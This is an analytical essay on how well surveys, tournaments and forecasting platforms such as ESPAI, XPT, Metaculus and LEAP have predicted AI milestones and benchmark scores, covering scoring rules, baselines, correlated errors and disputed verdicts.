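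Questions with distant deadlines introduce this error unnoticed, because they can resolve early only one way. "Will AI do this before 2036?" can resolve as yes at any time before then, but can't resolve as no until 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the XPT question on the year AI would first win Mathematical Olympiad gold, which could be settled in 2025 only because AI succeeded. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of one set of test questions, and at least 10 per cent of another, had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by now. For a survey that asks for dates, that means choosing one cut-off date and scoring the forecast probability that each milestone on the original list would happen by then.

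### Baselines

A forecast is useful only if it scores better than a simple baseline that requires no expertise. The weakest baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every possible answer the same probability. On a yes-or-no question, that means 50 per cent and a Brier score of 0.25. Picking each probability at random between 0 and 100 per cent gives a worse expected score of 0.33, so a forecaster can beat random guessing and still do worse than someone who always says 50 per cent.

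Average scores are a better way to compare forecasts than counts of wins. Commenting on an analysis of Metaculus' AI forecasts, Muehlbacher notes that even a perfect forecast for the total of two dice beats a uniform guess on only two rolls in three. The uniform guess gives each total a one-in-eleven chance, so it scores better on 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, which are all less likely than that. On average the perfect forecast still has the better log score, −2.27 against −2.40. Muehlbacher also questions using the last forecast before a question closes, since many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved. He would rather average each forecast's score over the time the question was open.

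The no-change baseline assumes that the latest known value will not change. It is hard to beat for things that move slowly but easy for AI benchmarks, though its accuracy depends heavily on the starting value. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 per cent and the result was 80.9, a miss of 7.1 points. The record when the survey opened was 55 per cent, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 25.9 points. But while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7 for its o3 model, and a no-change forecast from that score would have missed by only 9.2. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* rejects that score because it allowed o3 five attempts at each problem.

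Trend extrapolation carries the recent rate of change forward, and whether forecasters beat it also depends on the choice of starting point. The same respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Many of them mentioned revenue doubling or tripling each year. Tripling the $4.7 billion that the organisers had shown them gives $14.1 billion, which is further from the outcome than the median forecast. But part of the $4.7 billion figure dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer than the median.

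In the XPT, individual forecasters were no more accurate than predictions that assumed either no change or a continuation of the past trend, so an expert forecast isn't necessarily more informative than a simple extrapolation.

### How much evidence thirty milestones provide

A single advance in language models can improve translation, coding and essay writing in the same year. If experts underestimate that advance, they will underestimate progress on all three tasks, so treating the errors as three separate failures counts the same mistake three times.

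There is a simple correction. Suppose the scores on n questions vary equally and the average correlation between any two of them is r. The average of all n scores is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the formula to repeated answers from a language model, but it holds for any equally correlated measurements. Thirty milestones count as thirty if r is 0, about eight if r is 0.1, and about two (30 / 15.5) if r is 0.5. Adding more milestones of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, three hundred milestones still count as slightly less than two.

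The value 0.5 is only an illustration. The right figure for forecasts of AI milestones is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero. Epoch AI notes that performance on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey is quite correlated across models, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general capability. This doesn't give r directly, because errors in forecasting the scores can be less correlated than the scores themselves.

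Correlated outcomes also make it harder to tell who is good at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether a long series of later tosses will come up heads two times in three or one time in three. A sensible forecaster, who doesn't know which, gives heads a 50 per cent chance every time and gets an average log score of −0.69. A gambler who always gives heads a two-thirds chance gets −0.64 if the hidden coin favours heads and −0.87 if it favours tails, which is worse on average. But a second gambler will be betting on tails, and in a long contest one of the two gamblers will nearly always beat the sensible forecaster.

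The outcomes of many AI forecasting questions might all depend on whether progress in a given period is fast or slow. Someone who bet everything on fast progress will rank first after a fast period. Their success on thirty questions would look like repeated skill, but it may come from a single lucky guess. To address this, Paleka and colleagues propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each.

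### Disputed outcomes

All of these scores depend on agreement about what happened. If a forecast gave a milestone probability p, reversing the verdict on that milestone changes the average Brier score over n milestones by |1 − 2p|/n. With only five milestones, the change can be as much as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| D (30%) didn't happen | 0.11 |
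| B (60%) didn't happen | 0.23 |
| A (80%) didn't happen | 0.31 |
| B and D didn't happen | 0.15 |
| A didn't happen and E (10%) did | 0.47 |

Changing one verdict on whether a milestone was met can make the consensus look either excellent or worse than a uniform guess. In a list of thirty milestones, one verdict can shift the score by at most 0.03, but a judge who reads every milestone strictly may reverse several verdicts in the same direction.

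Vague wording causes many of the disputes. A milestone such as "write an essay that would get high marks" doesn't specify the school, the marker or the number of attempts. The 2016 ESPAI defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't check that, so Levermore counted only public results. His rule makes progress look slower than it was, because it treats AI as unable to do tasks that a lab has solved in secret or that no lab has tried.

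Survey organisers can also overlook published results. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, was 35 per cent. The organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 per cent with another model.

Even numerical benchmarks can be faulty or change after people have made their forecasts. If a tenth of a test's answer key is wrong, a forecast that AI will score 95 per cent may fail however capable the AI is. OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, had most of its tasks changed by its developers in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch AI first reported the year's best result as 66.3 per cent and later corrected it to 72.6. The median forecast was 60, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the question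 covered all seven original tasks, but the result used to settle it covered only five.

Sometimes the measure a question relies on is discontinued. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' danger in several areas. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the first two ratings and then, in April 2025, replaced its rating system. AI Digest announced that the weapons question would resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. A careful scorer would publish the Brier score for these forecasts both ways, as 0.14 without the weapons question and 0.26 with it counted as a yes, which is slightly worse than saying 50 per cent every time.

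## How the surveys of AI researchers have done

For more than fifty years, researchers have predicted when AI will reach human level. The early surveys asked about little else, so nobody could score them until the distant dates they predicted had arrived. In 2016, ESPAI also asked about 32 smaller milestones. AI has since reached many of them, so we can already score those forecasts.

### Before 2016

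In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had already predicted that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985. Michie's respondents were more cautious. Almost nobody expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, and the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 20-year forecasts had proved wrong by the early 1990s. The 50-year forecasts were for the early 2020s, when ChatGPT appeared, but they were also too early by ESPAI's definition of HLMI.

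Surveys remained rare, so people looking for a track record turned to published predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed, so their study isn't evidence that expertise makes no difference.

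The clustering may also reflect who publishes more than what researchers believe. Someone who thinks AI is a century away, or who has no firm opinion, seldom writes an article about it, whereas a survey goes to everyone on a list. AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, of very uneven quality, but Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of only 19 surveys when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

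Surveys have tended to put human-level AI further away than 15 to 25 years. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) asked four groups for the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of it. The earliest year they could give was 2012, and the median answer was 2040. The choice of respondents had some effect. The median was 2040 in the group drawn from AGI conferences, who were keenest on the subject, and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers.

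### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) scored ESPAI's milestones about 6.5 years after the survey. A task counted as feasible up to a year before a lab completed it, so he compared what labs had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, though he allowed for anything from 7 to 15. The respondents had expected about 9.

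The consensus had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and giving every milestone a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25. Levermore called this a fairly good job. However, giving each of the 32 milestones a 29 per cent chance, which matches the respondents' expected total of about nine, would have scored 0.22. The researchers were right about the overall pace, but their opinions on particular tasks improved their score very little.

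The respondents did have some idea which tasks AI would do first. Their forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was much worse, at 0.31. He did this only once, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, which is still clearly worse than 0.21. The respondents lost accuracy by giving low probabilities to several tasks that AI went on to do, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that progress had been faster than they expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

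He also tested whether the forecasts as a whole were too early or too late, by multiplying or dividing every date by 1.5. Both changes made the score worse. His method exaggerates the difference, because he rounded each forecast to a probability the respondents had stated. Drawing straight lines between the stated points gives the same order but much smaller gaps:

| Dates in the forecasts | Levermore's Brier score | With straight lines |
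|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As stated | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Changing one disputed verdict can shift the score by as much as these gaps. The test therefore gives some reason to doubt that the researchers' forecasts were too slow or too fast by half, but it can't rule out a smaller error.

### How much depends on the verdicts

Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then revised it to 0.21 after readers questioned some of his verdicts and he changed two. He had counted the computer game StarCraft as won, but reversed that because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8 per cent of players but not the very best. He had also said that AI couldn't yet explain its moves in a game, and changed that after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him. Because one verdict changed in each direction, the number of milestones he counted as achieved stayed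 at ten.

Only the change to the milestone for explaining moves affected the overall score. The forecast for StarCraft was 50 per cent, which scores the same whether or not the milestone was met. The forecast for explaining moves was 10 per cent, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81 when the milestone was counted as met. Averaged over 32 milestones, that rise adds 0.025, which is the whole difference between the two versions.

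Several other verdicts are just as debatable. Levermore decided that AI couldn't yet write a history essay that would earn high marks at high school, though many people were using ChatGPT to do this at the time. He also marked the Atari milestone as unmet, but Zhang and colleagues say that DeepMind's Agent57 met it in March 2020. The milestone requires AI to beat professional testers on "all Atari games", and Agent57 did so on a standard set of 57. Counting both milestones as met would raise the number met to 12 and the Brier score to 0.26, slightly worse than giving every milestone a 50 per cent chance.

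A strict judge could reject one of the milestones Levermore counted as met, which is to write Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. The language models that do this were trained on a great deal of published code, quite possibly including quicksort. If that disqualifies them, his score goes back to 0.19. Whether the 2016 forecasts look respectable or poor depends on three or four such decisions.

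### Asking again in 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019, with 296 new respondents who had published at two leading conferences. They also wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined date those 49 gave for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

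The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones that both groups saw, even though the 2019 question was stricter. It asked when a lab would do the task and announce it, not just when a lab could do it. The 2019 group expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, about 25 years earlier than the 2016 group had, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, about 29 years earlier.

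By January 2022, Zhang and colleagues judged that AI had reached two of the milestones from the 2016 survey, poker and Atari, while the respondents' forecasts implied about four. It had reached one of the 2019 survey's milestones, Atari, while the forecasts implied 1.65. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The 2019 respondents still did poorly on Atari, because they gave even odds of reaching that milestone by 2024 and DeepMind announced Agent57 five or six months after they answered.

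AI has since reached the Putnam milestone too. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90. The model didn't sit the contest under exam conditions, but the survey's milestone required only equal performance. The 2016 respondents had given this a 50% chance of happening by 2051.

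The 2019 paper also raises a problem for Levermore's scoring, because it puts the 2016 survey's consensus for Atari at late 2033, while he puts it at 2026. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the combined answers of respondents who gave years and those who gave probabilities. Levermore used only the respondents who gave years, whose dates tend to be earlier. In the ten tasks he checked, asking for probabilities produced a later forecast in five, the same in three and an earlier one in two.

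He had a sensible reason for leaving out half the respondents. The nearest date they were asked about was ten years away, so their forecasts couldn't be checked until 2026. But his result, nine milestones expected and ten met, describes only the half that was probably more optimistic. The other half may well have expected fewer.

### The charge that 2016 was luck

In 2023 Scott Alexander graded the same milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, and was at first impressed by the forecasts. He found that the 2016 consensus had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one result fell outside the range between the respondents' 10 and 90 per cent dates. They had been 90 per cent sure that AI would beat the best humans at Angry Birds by 2022, but it hadn't.

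Alexander then looked at the 2022 round of ESPAI, which closed three months before ChatGPT came out. AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the 2022 consensus, and respondents had given less than a 10 per cent chance of AI reaching eight of them so early. AI had already reached some of them when the survey went out. The program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents expected AI to be good enough to win that tournament in 2027. They expected AI to sort unfamiliar images into groups and to write simple Python code in 2025, while Alexander dates both to 2021.

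One defence of the respondents is that the question misled them. A researcher who sees poker on a list of future achievements may assume that the organisers mean something harder. Alexander replies that ChatGPT reached five other milestones just after the survey closed, so it made sense to list those as future achievements. The respondents still put them between four and ten years away.

He suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable whatever the date, such as five or ten for a hard but approachable problem. Between 2016 and 2022, the consensus date for a typical milestone moved three years later, half the time that had passed. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the original dates, and would have moved six years if they had given the same number of years again. If he is right, the answers given in 2016 happened to suit the next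 six years, and the same habit produced inaccurate forecasts in 2022. Few respondents (45 of about 740) took both surveys, but the organisers drew both groups from the same two conferences.

Alexander reports that nine milestones came early and none late, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. A fairer test compares the number reached by then with the number the respondents expected. If they had given each of the 32 milestones a 10 per cent chance, they would have expected about three. AI had reached nine, or six after leaving out poker, image grouping and Python. Six is still more than expected, but ChatGPT accounts for five of them, so those five are closer to one mistake than to five separate ones.

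Alexander's grading isn't entirely consistent either. In his table for 2016, he counts AI as having learned to transcribe speech and to re-create a filmed scene from a new angle, but in his table for 2022, he marks both as unmet. Marking them as met in the 2022 table would strengthen his case, since the respondents had predicted both for 2027.

The errors on milestones that AI had already reached are harder to excuse, because respondents didn't need to foresee a breakthrough to avoid them. At the least, many respondents hadn't followed work outside their own area or were answering quickly. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that the 2022 respondents expected first and those that AI did first. This fits the 2016 result, where the consensus scored about the same as a single probability applied to every task. The 2016 forecasts did beat a random shuffle,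 so calling them pure luck goes too far, but both surveys provide only thin evidence that researchers know which tasks AI will do next.

### Milestones from 2023 and 2024

The 2023 ESPAI repeated all 32 milestones, including any that the organisers thought AI had already reached, and added seven. About 250 people answered on each. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, even though ChatGPT had been out for almost a year. The average change was one year.

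The table gives seven of the 2023 tasks, with the year by which the respondents gave at least even odds.

| Task | Even odds by | By late 2026 | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model, given a one-sentence instruction | 2028 | Met | Little |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 | Probably met | Some |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2033 at the latest | Met | Some |
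| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2033 at the latest | Met | Little |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | Before 2030 | Disputed | A great deal |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not met | Little |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Disputed | A great deal |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and the survey required the fine-tuned model to do better on a benchmark chosen beforehand. A test called PostTrainBench gives AI agents ten hours to fine-tune a small open model, and the leading agents have raised the model's scores well above their starting level. The instructions are longer than one sentence, but this difference hardly seems to matter.

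The payment website is harder to judge because the evidence comes from everyday use, not a formal test. Coding agents can build such sites from a written specification, but the survey's task also required secure payments and no further human input. A judge could reasonably want an independent security audit before agreeing that AI can do the task.

The evidence on the security flaw comes from the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The competing systems worked without human help. Besides the flaws that the organisers had planted, they found 18 real ones in open-source software and produced patches for 11. Engineers had spent two years building these systems for the task, which is quite different from giving a general model a one-sentence instruction.

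The forecast about an AI-written Top 40 song is hard to score because it was loosely worded. The survey asked only for a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, but Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported the forecast as a Top 40 song before 2030. In November 2025, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads. That takes only a few thousand sales, so it doesn't prove that AI can write a Top 40 hit. A lack of hits wouldn't prove that AI can't write one either, because many songs that are good enough never chart.

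The forecast for the research paper is hard to judge for the same reason, and the judgment matters more because the forecast date, 2042, is so far away. In 2025 a paper by an AI system from the company Sakana AI passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, one of the leading conferences. Workshops accept papers more readily than the conference itself does, and people chose which of the system's papers to submit. The forecast was 17 years too late if this paper counts, but its accuracy is still an open question if AI has to produce such papers reliably, on any question it is given.

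None of the seven dates had passed by late 2026, so, as in Alexander's count for 2022, none of the researchers' forecasts could yet have proved too early. But four tasks were met or probably met within three years, which is more than the forecasts suggest, since the respondents had put even odds at five to ten years. The four are weaker evidence than a random draw would be, because they are all software tasks and the list also includes folding laundry and assembling LEGO.

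The 2024 round can provide little evidence of accuracy so far, because even good forecasts would have few clear results after less than two years.

### Which way the errors lean

The 2016 forecasts are now ten years old, the age by which researchers gave many of the milestones an even chance of being reached. Their probabilities add up to about 18 milestones by 2026. In 2023 Alexander counted 11 that had been reached, and Atari and the Putnam bring the total to 13. A generous judge would also count translation, reading aloud, phone banking, imitating a particular singer and recognising an object after seeing it once, which makes 18. Other judges might reject some of these or add more. Either way, it is hard to argue that the researchers expected progress to be much too slow overall. They underestimated its speed in language, code and mathematics and overestimated it in games and robots, and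 these errors roughly cancelled.

Forecasts first tended to give dates that were too late in the 2022 survey, though the 2019 forecast for Atari hinted at this. The 2023 software tasks suggest the same tendency. Nearly all the evidence comes from the rapid improvement of language models, so it is a reason to expect earlier dates for work done on a computer. It is not a similar reason to expect earlier dates for physical work such as wiring a house, which HLMI also requires.

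## How tournaments, panels and platforms have done

Much of the argument over ESPAI's record is about loosely worded milestones, such as a song "good enough" to chart. Tournaments, panels and forecasting platforms usually ask narrower questions, such as what the best score by any AI system on a named test will be by a given date. This makes the forecasts easier to grade. The consensus on questions about test scores has usually been too low, a bias that was hard to see in the 2016 survey.

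### What the XPT's participants expected

Participants in the XPT first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, whose members debated the questions again before submitting new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

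About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count is probably right, since a reader's comment below the summary mentions 88 people in connection with one of the superforecasters' estimates.

The number of AI specialists matters more, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that it was small. Only five of them answered the question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so the domain experts' forecast of a 9 per cent chance is weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

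By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. Three of the AI questions were about scores on published tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, with its log score in brackets (nearer to zero is better). The probabilities are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

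| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% (−2.38) | 21.4% (−1.54) |
| MMLU | 7.2% (−2.63) | 25% (−1.39) |
| QuALITY | 20.1% (−1.60) | 43.5% (−0.83) |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% (−3.77) | 8.6% (−2.45) |
| Average | 9.7% (−2.60) | 24.6% (−1.55) |

These scores can't be compared with the −0.69 for always saying 50 per cent, because the questions asked for a number or a year and so had many possible answers. They do allow a comparison between the groups, and a gap of 1.04 in the average log score means that the experts typically gave the outcome almost three times the probability that the superforecasters did.

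These results favour the experts, but only weakly, because one wave of progress in language models lies behind all four outcomes. If the questions were independent, the ratios could be multiplied together, and the four outcomes would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. With an average correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the four would count as only 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio would fall to about five, a lead that a few more questions could easily reverse.

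Neither group did well. The Olympiad result surprised nearly everyone, and the participants also misjudged the cost of the most expensive training run up to 2024. The summary of their AI forecasts noted that this forecast was wrong before that date had passed. It must have been too low, because a record cost can only go up.

### Accuracy on everything else

Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The tournament's best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse, averaging 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is like falling from the middle of the field to the bottom 3 per cent.

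Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference between the best and worst groups. If scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to move an average forecaster above 84 per cent of participants. The median of thirty ordinary participants is therefore probably a better guide than one excellent forecaster's opinion. But the median can't remove an error that participants share, as they did in their forecasts about AI tests.

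The Forecasting Research Institute also found weak evidence that the median forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extending the recent trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming more of the same works well on such questions, but it would have done badly on the MATH benchmark. So the result gives little reason to assume that AI will stand still, though it does justify asking forecasters who depart from a trend to explain why.

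### Knowledge or optimism?

The experts' lead on AI questions suggests that they understood something the superforecasters didn't. Their record on climate technology makes this less certain.

Participants also made forecasts about two climate technologies, and both superforecasters and experts were far too optimistic, the experts more so each time. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, which is made using renewable electricity, was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the superforecasters expected plants to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million. The plants captured 0.01 million.

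In all six cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate in the four cases where the technology exceeded expectations and less accurate in the two where it fell short. Someone with no special knowledge who made each of the superforecasters' forecasts more optimistic would have had the same pattern of results.

The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so the optimism of one group of people can't explain both results. A selection effect could explain them. People tend to work on a technology because they think it will succeed, and colleagues who agree may strengthen that view. If so, the AI experts were right because they happened to work in the field that advanced quickly.

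AI experts could also have had good reasons that climate experts lacked. For example, they would have seen how regularly test scores rose as models got larger, while a hydrogen expert may have no way to foresee interest rates or subsidies. AI questions on which progress was disappointing would help to choose between the two explanations, because the experts would deserve credit for knowledge only if they had expected the disappointment. Progress was not disappointing on any of the four AI questions, so they don't provide that test.

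The same tournament asked when advanced AI would exist. The superforecasters' median was 2060, while the median among nine AI specialists was 2046. The specialists' better record on test scores is some reason to lean towards the earlier date, but not enough to adopt it outright, because there were only nine of them and they may be more hopeful about their own field.

### Test scores since 2021

Forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH in a contest before the XPT. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform, of the best score on each of four tests on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected 12.7 per cent on MATH in 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent was extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3 per cent.

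The forecasters had very little evidence to use, because MATH was new and the only published results came from two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The platform may have added to the problem. A participant commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the first results, complained that Hypermind sometimes limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. He was 90 per cent sure the MATH score would have fallen above his 95th percentile even without the limit. For MMLU, he thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a wider spread would have brought the result inside his range.

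Steinhardt wondered whether the forecasters he had hired were especially good at AI questions, or were trying very hard. But as a check, he had also consulted forecasters who specialised in AI, and the results surprised them too.

In July 2022, after seeing a forecast miss by almost 38 points, he changed his expectations and registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the scores on 30 June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, slightly below his median forecast (41st percentile), and the best MMLU score was 86.4 per cent, slightly above his median (66th percentile). Two results are too few to show that anyone is well calibrated, but they are a great improvement on the year before.

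The XPT's participants could have learned the same lesson, since the 50.3 per cent result was public for most of their tournament. They still gave low probabilities to the later scores, though they were forecasting further ahead than Steinhardt was.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also claims, on thin evidence, that AI experts underestimated progress on these tests even more than the forecasters did. Steinhardt reported that he and other experts he had talked to had expected too little progress, and he guessed that a typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted less than he did. These were impressions from conversation. In the XPT, both groups gave numerical forecasts, and the experts' were more accurate.

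Forecasts of AI test scores were more accurate in the 2025 AI Digest survey. Its respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than ESPAI's respondents do. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, according to Epoch AI. On RE-Bench, where 1 is human expert performance, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where respondents expected 62 per cent and AI reached 82. Some had thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

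These respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI, so their success could mean that enthusiasts make better forecasts, or that events in 2025 happened to match what enthusiasts expected. They made errors in both directions, overestimating the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem (2 per cent, against an actual 0.6) and underestimating the AI companies' revenue by almost half.

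### Which way Metaculus leans

Metaculus has a longer record on AI than any of these contests, and its forecasts have not all been too low. By early 2023, 152 of its AI questions had resolved, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 asking for a number or date. Metaculus' own analysis found that forecasts on both kinds were significantly better than chance but worse than the site's average over all subjects. An earlier study of 64 resolved questions found weak signs that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did.

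*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked more closely at the direction of the errors. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019 and offered prize money. Of its 111 questions, 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023.

To look for bias, Prieto took the final forecast on each question and found the probability it gave to a result no higher than the actual one. Suppose the forecast gave a 90 per cent chance that the best score on some test would be 70 or lower, and the best score was 70. That question gets a value of 0.9. If forecasts lean neither way, the values from many questions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means that results kept coming in higher than forecasters expected. (Where a lower number meant faster progress, he reversed the scale.)

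Over all the questions, the values were spread evenly and showed no sign of bias, because opposite errors on different subjects had cancelled out. Metaculus underestimated progress on AI tests. It overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, although that last error could be due to chance. Errors on language and robotics cancelled out in much the same way in the 2016 ESPAI.

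One interpretation is that AI gets better at tests faster than people expect but changes the rest of the world more slowly. Prieto is wary of this interpretation. Some of the computing questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two years later, the AI Digest respondents made the opposite mistake about the economy, expecting far less revenue than the companies earned.

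When a forecast was too optimistic, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. The forecasters were overconfident when they expected fast progress, so shifting every forecast in one direction wouldn't have fixed the problem.

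The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. On Metaculus' scale, where a uniform guess scores zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. About 70 per cent of them beat a uniform guess. In an earlier and smaller tournament, a mixed group of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. The higher average might reflect better forecasters or easier questions, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

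Accuracy was not noticeably lower for forecasts with about two years to run than for those with less than one, or higher for questions that attracted a hundred forecasters than for those that attracted twenty-five. The first finding is mildly encouraging about two-year forecasts, but it is not evidence about twenty-year forecasts.

### Early results from LEAP

LEAP began in 2025, so few of its questions have reached their deadlines. On two of the questions, AI progressed quickly enough to show how the forecasts were doing long before their deadlines.

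Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question can no longer resolve below that score, so the median forecast for 2026 was less than half the eventual figure.

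The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set contained only 15. The forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The new model therefore raised the number of problems that any model could solve from three to five. The experts did underestimate it, but with so few problems, one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points to a model's score.

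The second question used a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

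On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This doubled the previous record and already exceeded the public's forecast for the year. The experts' forecast was only 10 per cent above the new record. It will probably prove too low as well, since the Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

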